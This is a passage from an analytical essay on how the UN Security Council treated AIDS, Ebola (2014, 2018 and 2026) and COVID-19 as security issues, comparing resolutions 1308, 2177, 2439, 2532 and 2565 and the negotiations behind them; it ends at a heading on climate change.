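Many security scholars regard AIDS as the first infectious disease to be securitized, according to *Securitizing HIV/AIDS*, an article on China's response. They point to the speeches of January 2000, the resolution that followed, and the new policies and money devoted to the problem. *HIV, AIDS and Securitisation* (2010), a conference paper, instead argues that securitization is a matter of degree, because some governments, ministries and individuals accepted AIDS as a security issue more readily than others did. The second view fits the Council's record better. Holbrooke said before the vote that AIDS was as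 great a security challenge as any since the founding of the UN, but the resolution that all fifteen members adopted said only that it "may pose a risk", and the Council took no measures outside normal politics.

### The evidence for a link between AIDS and conflict

The speakers in 2000 relied on different causal claims. Some said that AIDS was destroying armies, others that it was weakening whole states, and others that soldiers and peacekeepers were spreading it.

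The claim about armies came with the most striking numbers, but they were less reliable than they sounded. Canada said in January that defence ministries in sub-Saharan Africa reported average infection rates of 20 to 40 per cent. Bangladesh said that nearly half of the armed forces were affected in many countries of the region. If such figures were right, armies would lose experienced commanders, and African countries would struggle to supply peacekeepers. States reported another figure inconsistently. The Netherlands, citing UNAIDS, said that HIV infection might be two to five times higher among soldiers than among civilians. In July Malaysia attributed the same multiple to a UN report, but applied it to sexually transmitted diseases in general. A high rate of gonorrhoea, for example, does not establish an equally high rate of HIV.

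In *HIV/AIDS and security*, Barnett and Prins (2006) reviewed the evidence on the subject, including the supposedly well-understood link between the epidemic and the movements of soldiers and other uniformed personnel. They found the evidence strikingly patchy and said that others had over-interpreted it. They did the research for UNAIDS, the source of some of the figures that governments had quoted, so their verdict is harder to dismiss as the work of sceptics.

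The argument about weakened states relied on a longer chain of causes. AIDS would kill teachers, doctors, officials and workers, leave millions of orphans and overwhelm public services. The resulting poverty and anger would cause more conflict in countries that were already unstable. There was evidence for the first steps. France noted in July that life expectancy in some African countries had fallen back to the levels of the early 1970s. There was much less evidence that social disaster would lead to war. *HIV/AIDS, conflict and security in Africa*, a review, found little evidence that HIV threatened the security of states in the traditional sense. The harm it identified was weaker labour forces and money diverted from development to care.

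Before the Council voted, Malawi's ambassador reminded members that some of the worst-affected countries, namely Malawi, Botswana, Zimbabwe and South Africa, had been stable, with no conflict for a decade or two. He was arguing that violence could not fully explain the spread of AIDS. His examples also count against the claim that AIDS causes war, since these countries had very high infection rates but were at peace. They don't settle the matter, because in 2000 most of the expected deaths were still to come and instability might have followed later.

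Holbrooke had already made the third claim, that peacekeepers carried the virus, in 1992. He visited the UN mission in Cambodia that year as a private citizen, concluded that its troops were spreading AIDS, and wrote to its leaders about it. In July 2000 he told the Council that peacekeepers without proper training might be spreading the disease inadvertently. Indonesia asked at the same meeting whether HIV and peacekeeping were "genuinely interrelated, or are they meant to be interrelated?" It said nobody yet had a clear picture of the connection, but it supported training and medical checks.

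Indonesia's position was sensible. Training soldiers to avoid infection is cheap and protects them and the people they meet, even if peacekeepers account for only a small share of new cases. The case for the Council's practical requests therefore did not depend on the more dramatic claims made in their support. The general idea that war can spread HIV, through rape, displacement and the collapse of clinics, has better support, including some later statistical work. Malawi's examples show only that an epidemic can become severe without a war.

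The United States raised AIDS partly because of how security officials think about disease. *The National Security Implications of HIV/AIDS* explains that they look for effects on a state's military, political and economic interests. This partly explains why they do not treat noncommunicable diseases as threats, although these cause comparable death and illness. In the same month as Gore's speech, the US National Intelligence Council, which prepares assessments for the American government, published a report on infectious diseases. The Cairo Review's *Governing a World with HIV and Aids* says that the report contributed to a wave of publications on how AIDS might undermine armies and states, and that most of these publications had little evidence and relied on anecdote.

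Most systematic research came after the Council had acted. The AIDS, Security and Conflict Initiative commissioned 29 research projects, which de Waal drew together in *Reframing governance, security and conflict in the light of HIV/AIDS* (2010). Colin McInnes, in an article also called *HIV/AIDS and security* (2006) and published in the same journal issue as Barnett and Prins's, judged the Council's case "somewhat speculative" and thought that pessimistic follow-up work had turned it into an orthodoxy. He regarded AIDS as a tragedy and a danger to individuals, but was less sure that it endangered national security. McInnes and Simon Rushton later concluded in *HIV, AIDS and security* (2010) that the link between AIDS and security was not straightforward and varied from case to case.

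These findings undermine the speeches of January 2000 more than they undermine resolution 1308. Gore had said that no one could doubt the threat to security, while the Council had said only that there might be one. That cautious wording attracted fifteen votes, and it also meant that the members had little to retract when the evidence proved weak.

### The subject after 2000

The General Assembly held its special session on AIDS in June 2001. The Council issued a presidential statement on 28 June, the day after the session closed, and another on 18 July 2005. In both, the Council kept to HIV/AIDS and peacekeeping.

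On 7 June 2011, during Gabon's presidency, the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1983, which gave more attention to the people living where peacekeepers serve, including women and girls exposed to sexual violence in war. The Council encouraged missions to include HIV prevention, treatment and care in their existing tasks, such as helping former fighters return to civilian life. It again left the wider response to the rest of the UN system.

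Namibia had requested an annual meeting on HIV/AIDS, and Holbrooke had endorsed the idea on the spot, but it did not become a lasting practice. The Council adopted texts on the subject in 2000, 2001, 2005 and 2011, and has not adopted another resolution on it since. The July 2000 meeting had given HIV/AIDS its own agenda heading, but by June 2025 it had dropped off the list of matters of which the Council was seized, evidently because no government had asked to keep it there.

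## Declaring an outbreak a threat to peace: Ebola and resolution 2177

The Council first called a disease a threat to international peace and security on 18 September 2014, when it unanimously adopted resolution 2177 on the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. Its resolutions on HIV/AIDS never described that epidemic in those terms. The Council adopted resolution 2177 nine days after the United States proposed a meeting and less than three days after the first draft, whereas it had taken six months to move from a first meeting on HIV/AIDS to a cautious resolution about peacekeepers.

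### August and September 2014

Health authorities confirmed the outbreak in Guinea on 22 March 2014, and the virus soon reached Liberia and Sierra Leone. On 20 June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) declared the epidemic "totally out of control". The Council touched on it in July at a meeting on the UN's West Africa office, and expressed "deep concern" in a press statement that also covered several other regional problems. Most governments still saw Ebola as a health crisis and not a security issue, according to Security Council Report's *October 2014 Monthly Forecast* (2014).

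On 8 August the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, declared a public health emergency of international concern. Under the International Health Regulations, the main treaty on the spread of disease, this declaration allows WHO's Director-General to issue temporary, non-binding recommendations to governments.

The Council became closely involved only after unrest in Liberia, where the UN had a peacekeeping mission. On 16 August protesters took over an isolation centre in the capital, Monrovia, and 17 patients escaped. The government then quarantined West Point, a slum of about 70,000 people. Four days later residents clashed with security forces, who used tear gas and live ammunition, and a boy died. The UN had been reducing its mission, and in mid-August Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon had recommended further reductions. On 28 August he instead asked the Council to keep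 the mission as it was for three more months.

The next day the presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone wrote to Ban asking for urgent help and a UN resolution on a comprehensive response. Other governments had closed their borders to the three countries, and airlines and shipping companies had suspended services. The presidents called the results "virtual economic sanctions and trade embargos". Security Council Report's *Security Council Meeting and Resolution on Ebola Crisis* (2014) traces the resolution's wording on travel and trade to this letter.

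The presidents had written to the Secretary-General, so another government still had to bring the matter to the Council. WHO could not do so because, according to The Global Observatory, a website on UN affairs, its Director-General has no formal way to recommend a subject to the Council, even through the Secretary-General. Ban could have used Article 99, and his predecessor, Kofi Annan, had said in 2005 that he was ready to do so for an overwhelming outbreak. But the United States, which held the Council's presidency that September, acted first. On 9 September the UN's envoy to Liberia told the Council that the epidemic was the gravest threat to the country since its civil war. In the closed consultations that followed, the American ambassador, Samantha Power, proposed an emergency meeting on Ebola.

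By 16 September WHO had counted 4,985 reported cases and 2,461 deaths, with half the cases in the previous three weeks. WHO now thought its August projection of 20,000 cases was probably too low. On the same day President Barack Obama announced that the United States would send 3,000 military personnel to the region and build 17 treatment centres with 1,700 beds. Power could therefore ask other governments for help after her own had made a large commitment. In its invitation to the meeting, the United States asked speakers to announce specific contributions.

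The United States circulated its draft late on 15 September. The members held one round of negotiations on the 16th, and American and Russian diplomats then held separate talks with each other. On the 17th the United States put the draft "under silence", meaning it would stand unless a member objected before a deadline. The Council met the following afternoon under an existing agenda item, "Peace and security in Africa". Before the vote, Jackson Niamah, an MSF health worker, told members by video link from Monrovia that people were sitting at the gates of MSF's treatment centres, "literally begging for their lives".

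### Who sponsored the resolution

Accounts of the vote give either 130 or 134 co-sponsors. The United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014) records Power telling the meeting that 130 countries had co-sponsored the text, the most in the Council's history. The figure to use is 134, from the official draft (UN Security Council, 2014), which lists the co-sponsors, including all fifteen Council members. The UN reissued the draft on 19 September, so the last few governments probably signed after Power's staff had written her speech.

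Resolution 2177 had 134 co-sponsors, but they did not necessarily all endorse its finding that the Ebola outbreak was a threat to peace. Colombia co-sponsored it but told the Council that the crisis was not strictly a security matter and that the General Assembly should decide which body was competent. Brazil and Namibia also co-sponsored it, although in 2000 both had placed AIDS outside the Council's mandate. Many governments presumably signed because they wanted to help fight Ebola and had no strong view on the legal wording. Cuba did not sign, though it was sending 165 doctors and nurses to Sierra Leone. India, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan did not sign either.

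### What the Council asked for

In the operative paragraphs, the Council addressed almost everyone who could help, including private companies.

| Addressed to | Verb | What the Council wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone | "Encourages" | Faster national systems for diagnosis, isolation, treatment and public education |
| Member states | "Calls on" | An end to general travel and border restrictions; field hospitals, laboratories, staff and airlift |
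| Airlines and shipping companies | "Calls on" | Continued links with the affected countries |
| Member states and regional organisations | "Urges" | Immediate technical expertise and medical capacity |
| Member states | "Urges" | Compliance with WHO's temporary recommendations |
| The Secretary-General | "Requests" | A faster response by UN bodies, and a platform for public information |
| WHO | "Encourages" | Stronger technical leadership and support |
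| The Council itself | "Decides" | To remain seized of the matter |

These requests went much further than those in resolution 1308. The Council specified how governments should treat trade and travel with three countries and what equipment they should send, but its wording left them free to refuse. The only thing it "decided" was to keep the matter on its agenda.

### A threat finding without Chapter VII

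In the preamble to resolution 2177, the Council determined that the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak in Africa "constitutes a threat to international peace and security". This is the language of Article 39. When the Council intends to impose sanctions or authorise force, it normally adds that it is acting under Chapter VII, but it left that phrase out here.

The Council's finding of a threat to peace met the Charter's precondition for binding measures, but the Council did not impose any, so a government could ignore the Council and keep its border closed without breaching the Charter. The finding alone also gave the UN no right to operate in the three countries against their will, so the UN relied on their consent, which they had given.

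Lawyers disagreed about which part of the Charter the Council had used. *The UN Security Council Takes up Ebola*, posted on the international law blog Opinio Juris on the day of the vote, placed the resolution under Chapter VI, "apparently due to concerns from Russia". In *Ebola, WHO, and the United Nations*, Burci and Quirin (2014), two lawyers at WHO, thought the finding of a threat to peace pointed to Chapter VII as the legal basis. They added that the finding appeared only in the preamble and that the Council had taken no enforcement action. Before the meeting, Security Council Report had said only that the draft was "not under Chapter VII", which does not necessarily mean it was under Chapter VI.

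The Chapter VI reading is hard to reconcile with the text. In 2014 there was no dispute to settle, and the Council went beyond Chapter VI's "likely to endanger" by saying that a threat already existed. A simpler explanation is that the Council made an ordinary Article 39 finding and then issued only recommendations, as that article allows. The choice of reading made no practical difference to governments in 2014, since neither produced a binding duty. It matters more as a precedent, because if the finding falls under Article 39, the Council has accepted that a natural outbreak can justify using its strongest powers.

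Burci and Quirin doubted that those powers would have been much use, because enforcement needs a target and the Council can't impose sanctions on a virus. This is a good point about Ebola itself but a weaker one about the human response, since the Council could in principle have ordered governments to reopen their borders. In 2004 a panel appointed by the Secretary-General had imagined the Council working with WHO to enforce quarantines under Chapter VII. Either measure would have turned a request for solidarity into an order to some of the states whose support the United States wanted. It is doubtful that the draft would then have passed in three days, or perhaps at all.

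### What Russia and others wanted

Russia objected during the negotiations to describing the outbreak as a threat to international peace and security. According to Security Council Report, the United States kept the finding but qualified the outbreak's "unprecedented extent" with the words "in Africa". This change secured Russia's agreement but narrowed the precedent. The Council found only that one outbreak, on one continent, had become a threat because of its scale, not that epidemics, or even Ebola, threaten peace in general.

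Russia then co-sponsored the resolution. According to the UN's summary of the meeting, the Russian delegate described Russia's aid, including a specialist team in Guinea, and did not discuss whether the outbreak was a security threat. China's ambassador also spoke only about aid, long-term health needs and the UN's coordinating role. Russia and China are usually the permanent members most wary of widening the Council's agenda, yet both voted for the finding that the outbreak was a threat to peace, and neither defended it.

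Other members defended it. France said the outbreak was a threat, particularly because some of the affected countries were just emerging from conflict. Rwanda thought the Council's involvement "clearly justified" because Ebola put at risk what peacekeeping had achieved. Chile went furthest, saying that threats to peace were not limited to armed conflict and that the Council was bound to act.

Argentina accepted that Ebola was more than a health problem, but blamed inequality and wanted the General Assembly to take responsibility for the emergency health mission that Ban had just announced. The Assembly endorsed the mission the next day. The Council had allowed for this view in the preamble, where it recognised WHO's "central role" and emphasised the roles of the Assembly and the Economic and Social Council, much as it had in 2000.

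In the preamble, the Council justified its finding by saying that the outbreak was already undermining stability in the worst-affected countries and might lead to more unrest unless contained. The violence up to then had been limited, and the clash at West Point was the main example. There was better evidence of pressure on governments. Liberia's foreign minister told the meeting that the outbreak had diverted his government from controlling small arms and finding work for young people, some of them former fighters, and that expected economic growth had fallen from 5.9 to 2.5 per cent. WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, warned that the hardest-hit governments were being pushed towards "the brink of State failure".

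The finding was therefore partly a forecast. None of the three countries went back to war, but this doesn't show the forecast was wrong, because large amounts of aid arrived in the meantime. The argument at least had a shorter causal chain than the one about AIDS, since in Monrovia a deadly clash followed a quarantine within days.

### Why agreement came so quickly

The presidents of the three affected countries had asked for a UN resolution, and their foreign ministers came to New York to welcome it. Council members could hardly raise the usual objection about sovereignty when the governments concerned were asking for more intervention. The resolution also accused nobody. "Ebola was not the making of any of our countries," Sierra Leone's minister said. The governments that had imposed travel restrictions came closest to being blamed, but the Council addressed them as a group and named none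 of them.

The Council also had to decide whether to extend its mission in Liberia, whose mandate was about to expire. Some countries with troops there were considering withdrawing them. On 4 September the Council met with the contributing countries solely to discuss Ebola, and on 15 September it adopted resolution 2176, which extended the mission until the end of the year. By the time Power's draft arrived, members had accepted that Ebola affected one of the Council's own operations, which made it easier to say that it also affected peace in the region.

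Timing also helped, because cases were doubling about every three weeks and a delegation would have struggled to justify asking for more time to consider the wording. The draft was also easy to support because it contained requests rather than orders, so a government could vote for it, offer whatever aid it chose and keep its own border policy.

One episode can't show which of these conditions was essential, especially since all of them favoured agreement at the same time. Russia's objection suggests that the lack of binding duties mattered a good deal. Russia was uneasy about finding a threat to peace even in a text that required nothing of it, so it would presumably have resisted the same finding as a basis for enforcement.

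US sponsorship also mattered, though this is easier to overlook. The United States held the Council presidency, had raised AIDS in the Council in 2000, and was about to send thousands of troops to Liberia. An elected member could have written the same draft but would have had more trouble persuading Russia within two days or setting an example for other governments to match.

### Resolution 2439 and the attacks on health workers

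The Council returned to Ebola on 30 October 2018, when it unanimously adopted resolution 2439 on an outbreak in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). The outbreak had fewer than 300 cases at the time, and a WHO committee had advised earlier that month against declaring an international emergency. Based on scale alone, this outbreak warranted the Council's attention less than the one in 2014.

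Unlike the 2014 outbreak, the later one in the Democratic Republic of the Congo took place during a war. Armed groups, notably the Allied Democratic Forces, were fighting government troops and UN peacekeepers in the affected area. Violence stopped health workers from reaching patients and tracing their contacts, and people fleeing the fighting could carry the virus elsewhere. In resolution 2439, the Council expressed serious concern that insecurity was hampering the response and helping the disease to spread. It condemned attacks by armed groups and insisted on safe access for medical and humanitarian workers. It did not repeat the 2014 finding that the outbreak itself was a threat to international peace and security.

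In 2014 the Council feared that disease would cause instability, while in the DRC in 2018 it feared that fighting would defeat efforts to control disease. The second argument is easier to make because the Council is used to dealing with the protection of medical staff in war, and nobody has to predict how an epidemic will affect a state. The Council also had less to gain from declaring the 2018 outbreak a threat to peace, because it had for years treated the conflict in the DRC as a threat to international peace and security, and its peacekeeping mission there already operated under Chapter VII.

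This makes resolution 2439 a more conventional precedent than resolution 2177, and possibly one that is easier to repeat. But it is useful only where a hazard coincides with an armed conflict. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone were at peace in 2014, so a resolution on attacks by armed groups would not have helped them.

### Health emergencies from 2024 to 2026

The Council does not appear to have handled any health emergency in this period as it handled Ebola in 2014. WHO declared mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, an international emergency in August 2024, but the Council adopted no resolution on it.

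The more telling case is the Ebola epidemic that the Congolese government declared on 15 May 2026. On 17 May, in *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), WHO determined that the outbreak in the DRC and Uganda was a public health emergency of international concern. The Bundibugyo virus is related to the one that caused the West African epidemic, but existing vaccines did not protect adequately against it. Xinhua's *UN chief regrets lack of int'l attention to Ebola, calls for action* (2026) reported 5,713 confirmed cases and 2,744 deaths by 25 August. Both figures were higher than WHO's totals two days before the Council adopted resolution 2177. Xinhua's *UN officials urge stronger Ebola response in DR Congo* (2026) reported a senior UN official's statement in July that 1,000 people had died in two months, whereas the first 1,000 deaths in West Africa took eight months.

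Even so, the Council seems to have treated the epidemic as part of the conflict in the DRC. It renewed its sanctions on the country on 29 June, and Xinhua's *UN Security Council renews DRC sanctions regime* (2026) describes the resolution without mentioning Ebola. UN News expected members to discuss the epidemic alongside ceasefire monitoring and tensions with Rwanda when the Council met on the DRC on 29 September, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres complained in August that "international attention, political focus and resources" were still lagging behind events, which suggests that the Council had not just declared the epidemic a threat to peace.

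The UN's practical response resembled its response in 2018 more than that in 2014. On 15 July a group of young people vandalised an Ebola treatment centre at Nyakunde, in Ituri province. UN peacekeepers set up a mobile base nearby the next day, as Global Issues' *After an Ebola centre was attacked, peacekeepers moved in next door* (2026) reported. They needed no new resolution because Ituri was already in the mission's core area of operations. In recommendations updated in late November, WHO (2026) was still calling for better security around the response.

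Several of the conditions that had helped in 2014 were present again, including a rapidly growing emergency and a UN mission in the affected region. The biggest change was in the position of the United States. *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026), an article on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, describes how Washington had cancelled about 80 per cent of its development agency's global health awards. Washington also barred travellers from the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan within days of WHO's declaration, whereas in 2014 Power had told the Council that sealing off the affected countries was counterproductive. The United States had sponsored the earlier resolution but was now much less likely to sponsor another, which is probably part of the reason none emerged.

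The wording of the 2014 resolution may also have made its finding harder to repeat. The Council based the finding on the outbreak's "unprecedented extent", and the West African epidemic eventually exceeded 28,000 cases, so a later outbreak can be very large and still fall short of that precedent. The Council could act less conspicuously by adding tasks on Ebola when it renews the mandate of its DRC mission, without arguing again about whether a disease is a threat to peace. The current mandate runs until 20 December 2026, according to Global Issues' *Security Council renews DR Congo peacekeeping mission amid renewed M23 offensives* (2025).

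## Agreeing a text while permanent members quarrel: COVID-19 and resolution 2532

The Council adopted its 2014 Ebola resolution less than three days after the first draft. In 2020 it took 100 days to support Secretary-General António Guterres's appeal for a ceasefire during the COVID-19 pandemic, although no member fundamentally opposed the idea. Much of the delay came from a dispute between China and the United States over whether to mention the World Health Organization. The resulting resolution 2532, adopted unanimously on 1 July 2020, described COVID-19 in weaker terms than the Council had used for Ebola.

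### From the appeal to the first meeting

WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020 and called it a pandemic on 11 March. A week later Estonia, then an elected member, proposed a Council press statement. According to Security Council Report's *Security Council Resolution on COVID-19* (2020), China and South Africa questioned the pandemic's link with international peace and security. They also doubted that the Council should comment on the global economy.

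On 23 March Guterres called for "an immediate global ceasefire in all corners of the world". In his appeal, published as the United Nations' *Secretary-General Calls for Global Ceasefire*, he cited the collapse of health systems in countries at war and the need for aid corridors. Around the same time President Emmanuel Macron of France opened talks among the permanent members on a resolution demanding a worldwide ceasefire. The talks soon stalled because the United States wanted the text to link the virus explicitly to China, and at first insisted on the name "Wuhan virus".

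At the end of March Tunisia circulated a separate draft among the ten elected members, who disagreed about sanctions. Guterres had suggested on 26 March that governments waive sanctions that weakened countries' ability to fight the pandemic, and South Africa wanted the Council to support this. European members replied that the United States would never accept it, and also worried about the European Union's own sanctions. South Africa blocked the elected members' draft shortly after 9 April, so the permanent members did not cause all of the early delay.

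The General Assembly adopted resolution 74/270, on global solidarity against COVID-19, on 2 April. The Council did not discuss the pandemic until 9 April, when it held a closed videoconference at the request of every elected member except South Africa. Guterres told the Council that COVID-19 was "a significant threat to the maintenance of international peace and security" (United Nations, *UN Secretary-General's remarks to the UN Security Council on the COVID-19 pandemic*). He listed eight risks, including postponed elections, stalled peace talks and terrorists taking advantage of distracted governments. He also reminded members of what the Council had done about HIV/AIDS and Ebola. After the meeting the Council issued its first press statement on the pandemic, which the Associated Press (2020) described as brief. In it, members supported Guterres's efforts and recalled "the need for unity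 and solidarity".

### The dispute over naming WHO

On 14 April President Donald Trump announced that the United States would stop funding WHO while it reviewed the agency's handling of the pandemic. By then France had persuaded China and the United States to call the virus COVID-19, and had satisfied Russia and the United States by exempting counter-terrorism operations from the ceasefire. France and Tunisia merged their drafts and presented the result on 23 April. Four days later they lengthened the proposed humanitarian pause from 30 days to 90, because some members thought 30 days was too short to deliver aid.

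The United States still refused any reference to WHO but offered to withdraw all its other proposals, including wording on "transparency" apparently aimed at China. China insisted on naming the agency, as the Council had done in its resolutions on HIV/AIDS and Ebola. On 5 May Russia and five elected members supported a reference, fearing that leaving WHO out would send a negative signal.

France and Tunisia then tried a vaguer phrase, "United Nations system, including specialized health agencies", and on 7 May they gave members a deadline to object. They believed the United States had agreed. The United States rejected the text the next day, after six weeks of negotiations, according to Inter Press Service's *US Pulls the Plug on a UN Global Cease-Fire Resolution* (2020). A State Department official blamed China for having "repeatedly blocked compromises", according to a summary of press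 reports by KFF, an American health policy organisation.

In June France and Tunisia found wording that both sides could accept. The draft would say that the Council had "considered" General Assembly resolution 74/270, in which the Assembly acknowledged WHO's crucial role, but the draft itself would not name WHO.

Russia objected at the last moment to a change made for the United States. Earlier drafts had welcomed the "efforts and measures" that Guterres had proposed, which could include waiving sanctions, but the final draft only recognised them. Russia said it would submit amendments but never did. Because the Council could not meet in person, members voted by letter within 24 hours, and all fifteen voted in favour.

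### What the Council demanded

The full text of resolution 2532 appears in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 1 July 2020 from the President of the Security Council* (2020). In the first operative paragraph, the Council "demands a general and immediate cessation of hostilities" in all situations on its agenda. In the second, it "calls upon" all parties to armed conflicts to begin a humanitarian pause of at least 90 consecutive days to allow aid deliveries and medical evacuations. The demand was stronger than the call for a pause, but it applied only to conflicts already on the Council's agenda, whereas Guterres had asked for a ceasefire everywhere.

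The Council exempted from the ceasefire military operations against Islamic State, Al-Qaida, the Al-Nusra Front, their associates and other terrorist groups that it had designated. Guterres had made no such exception. Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had refused to accept any limit on their counter-terrorism operations, so without the exemption there would have been no resolution. The exemption covered only groups on the Council's own lists, so a government could not claim it just by calling its opponents terrorists, although who counted as an associate was open to some dispute.

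The remaining requests were more routine. The Council asked the Secretary-General for updates and told peacekeeping missions to help host governments contain the pandemic, within their existing mandates. It also asked for "further steps towards" training peacekeepers to prevent infection, repeating a phrase from its 2000 resolution on HIV/AIDS.

At the end of the preamble, the Council considered that the "unprecedented extent" of the pandemic, a phrase it had also used about Ebola, was "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security". This Chapter VI wording stops short of declaring the pandemic a threat to peace and security, and is weaker than Guterres's statement to the Council in April. The negotiators' reasons are unclear, but the doubts that China and South Africa expressed in March may have encouraged caution. Elsewhere in the preamble, the Council made the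 fairly modest claims that violence can worsen the pandemic, that the pandemic can worsen the humanitarian effects of war, and that countries recovering from conflict could lose ground.

The legal scholar Pavone, in *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19*, treats the resolution as a non-binding recommendation under Chapter VI and argues that a threat finding would have allowed the Council to order a ceasefire under Chapter VII and threaten violators with sanctions. The preamble supports the Chapter VI reading, but the resolution also uses "demands", a word the Council often uses for obligations, so its legal status is less certain than Pavone suggests. A threat finding would have made enforcement legally possible but not likely. The Council had found Ebola to be a threat and still imposed no enforcement measures, and several permanent members were protecting their own military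 operations in 2020.

### Vaccines and resolution 2565

The dispute over WHO ended when the American government changed. On 20 January 2021, his first day in office, President Joe Biden reversed the decision to leave WHO, according to Security Council Report's *COVID-19* (2021). On 17 February the British foreign secretary, Dominic Raab, chaired a Council debate on vaccines and proposed a resolution calling for local ceasefires so that health workers could vaccinate people in war zones. Guterres told the meeting that ten countries had given 75 per cent of all doses, while more than 130 countries had received none.

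Russia objected to a general discussion of vaccine access as "beyond the competence of the Security Council", according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Calls Vaccine Equity Biggest Moral Test for Global Community*. The Russian representative said that WHO, the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council already dealt with most questions on the subject, and that the Council should concentrate on peacekeeping missions, peace processes and the ceasefire. The Himalayan Times reported that Russia offered to discuss progress on resolution 2532 but showed no interest in a new text.

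The Russian representative also claimed that in resolution 2532 the Council had supported Guterres's call to lift unilateral sanctions. The resolution did not mention sanctions and only recognised the "efforts and measures" Guterres had proposed, "in particular" the ceasefire. This vague wording had helped to secure fifteen votes in July, seven months before Russia cited it against sanctions. Estonia rejected any attempt to use the pandemic as a pretext for lifting sanctions, saying that existing humanitarian exemptions were enough.

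The United Kingdom circulated its draft on 18 February. During the negotiations, described in Security Council Report's *Security Council Resolution on COVID-19 vaccines* (2021), Russia asked the sponsors to repeat the paragraph about Guterres's proposals. The United States and European members strongly objected at first, then gave way. China asked several times for more time and tried unsuccessfully to restore a phrase about putting people at the centre of the response. The United Kingdom also replaced a 90-day reporting cycle with reports "frequently and as necessary". The Council adopted resolution 2565 unanimously on 26 February, and all fifteen members, including China and Russia, co-sponsored it.

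In the new text, published in *Letter dated 26 February 2021 from the President of the Security Council* (2021), the Council "demands" a humanitarian pause for vaccination, whereas in July it had only called for one. It set no minimum length for the pause, and kept the counter-terrorism exemption and the phrase "likely to endanger". This time it named WHO repeatedly. It also conceded that its earlier call for a ceasefire "was not fully heeded". If armed groups obstructed vaccination, the Council would consider "further measures", although Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, thought coercion extremely unlikely in its analysis *A Fresh Chance for the Security Council to Tackle COVID-19* (2021).

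The Council was more cautious about patents. Kenya had asked for intellectual property barriers to be removed so that more countries could make vaccines. The Council instead noted three times the need to "maintain incentives for the development of new health products". Philstar's *UN adopts resolution urging equitable access to vaccines* (2021) reported that WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, welcomed the vote but said that governments should waive intellectual property rights. African governments had been similarly disappointed over AIDS drugs in 2000. According to Security Council Report, the Council did not hold a session on carrying out resolution 2565 until July 2021.

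### Why Ebola went faster

The Council adopted a resolution 41 days after WHO declared an international emergency over Ebola, but took 153 days after the declaration on COVID-19. The table also includes the vaccine resolution, which the Council adopted almost as easily as the one on Ebola.

| | Ebola, 2014 | COVID-19, 2020 | COVID-19 vaccines, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 2177 | 2532 | 2565 |
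| First draft to adoption | Less than 3 days | About 3 months | 8 days |
| Led by | United States | France and Tunisia | United Kingdom |
| Sponsors | 134 | 2 | More than 110 |
| Effect on peace and security | "constitutes a threat" | "likely to endanger" | "likely to endanger" |
| WHO named? | Yes | No | Yes |

The difference was partly practical. In 2014 the UN had peacekeepers in Liberia who could help with transport and supplies, but in 2020 the virus spread early in countries such as Iran and Italy, where the UN had little or no humanitarian or security presence. Crisis Group's *Salvaging the Security Council's Coronavirus Response* (2020) reports that members spent early April arguing about what a resolution should cover. Tunisia first wanted to include medical training and vaccine development, but most diplomats thought the Council should keep to security. They settled on the ceasefire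 because it clearly fell within the Council's mandate.

The United States, which had led the effort against Ebola, did not organise a comparable one in 2020, and China did not take its place. The two governments had cooperated against Ebola, for which neither blamed the other. Over COVID-19, the United States wanted the Council to hold China responsible, but China could veto any text that did so.

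The vaccine resolution suggests that this quarrel mattered more than the subject itself. Once the United States supported WHO again, members agreed on a longer and more detailed text in about a week. The comparison is imperfect, because in 2021 the negotiators could reuse wording from resolution 2532 and had a more specific task. Still, the pandemic's scale clearly did not make agreement easier, and it gave governments more to argue about, including sanctions, the economy and their own handling of the virus.

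### The penholders' choices

By early May, France and Tunisia had a draft that nearly everyone supported, apart from a few words about WHO. Dropping those words would have given the United States what it wanted, against the wishes of China and six other members, and would have looked like disowning the UN's health agency during a pandemic. Estonia and Germany proposed a shorter text centred on the ceasefire, but it attracted little support. Pavone sees some merit in leaving WHO out, since the Council could then deal with the pandemic's effects on conflicts while WHO managed the health response. The ceasefire did not depend on mentioning WHO, and in the end the final text did not name it.

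Another possibility was to call a vote and see whether China or the United States would veto a ceasefire. Some members favoured this in early May, but France and Tunisia declined. Article 27 exempts only procedural matters from the veto, so the United States could have vetoed the draft even though it was only a recommendation, contrary to what Pavone argues. A vote might have embarrassed one side into giving way, but a veto would have visibly weakened Guterres's appeal.

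France and Tunisia kept negotiating, which preserved the chance of a unanimous vote but delayed a resolution meant to support temporary ceasefires past the time when it could have been most useful. By early April, according to Guterres, armed groups in almost a dozen countries had responded positively to his appeal. Many had resumed fighting by July, and Crisis Group later wrote that the resolution was "a dead letter" by the time the Council adopted it.

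The sponsors could also have taken the ceasefire to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly had adopted resolution 74/270 only ten days after Guterres's appeal. But it can only recommend a ceasefire, and it does not control the mandates of the Council's peacekeeping missions. Those limits might have been acceptable, since the Council attached no penalty to ignoring its own demand. France and Tunisia eventually referred to resolution 74/270 instead of WHO. They could have tried this when the talks broke down in May, since the resolution already existed, though the United States had just rejected an equally indirect reference.

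## Seeking a general resolution on climate change, 2007 to 2021

The Council moved far more slowly on climate change than on COVID-19, on which it adopted two resolutions within 13 months of WHO's emergency declaration. It first debated climate change in April 2007 but did not vote on a general resolution until 13 December 2021. A general resolution here means one on climate and security as a whole rather than on a particular country or conflict. Twelve members voted for the draft, which 113 governments had sponsored, but Russia vetoed it. The only general text the Council agreed on in those years was a presidential statement in 2011.

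### The British debate of 2007

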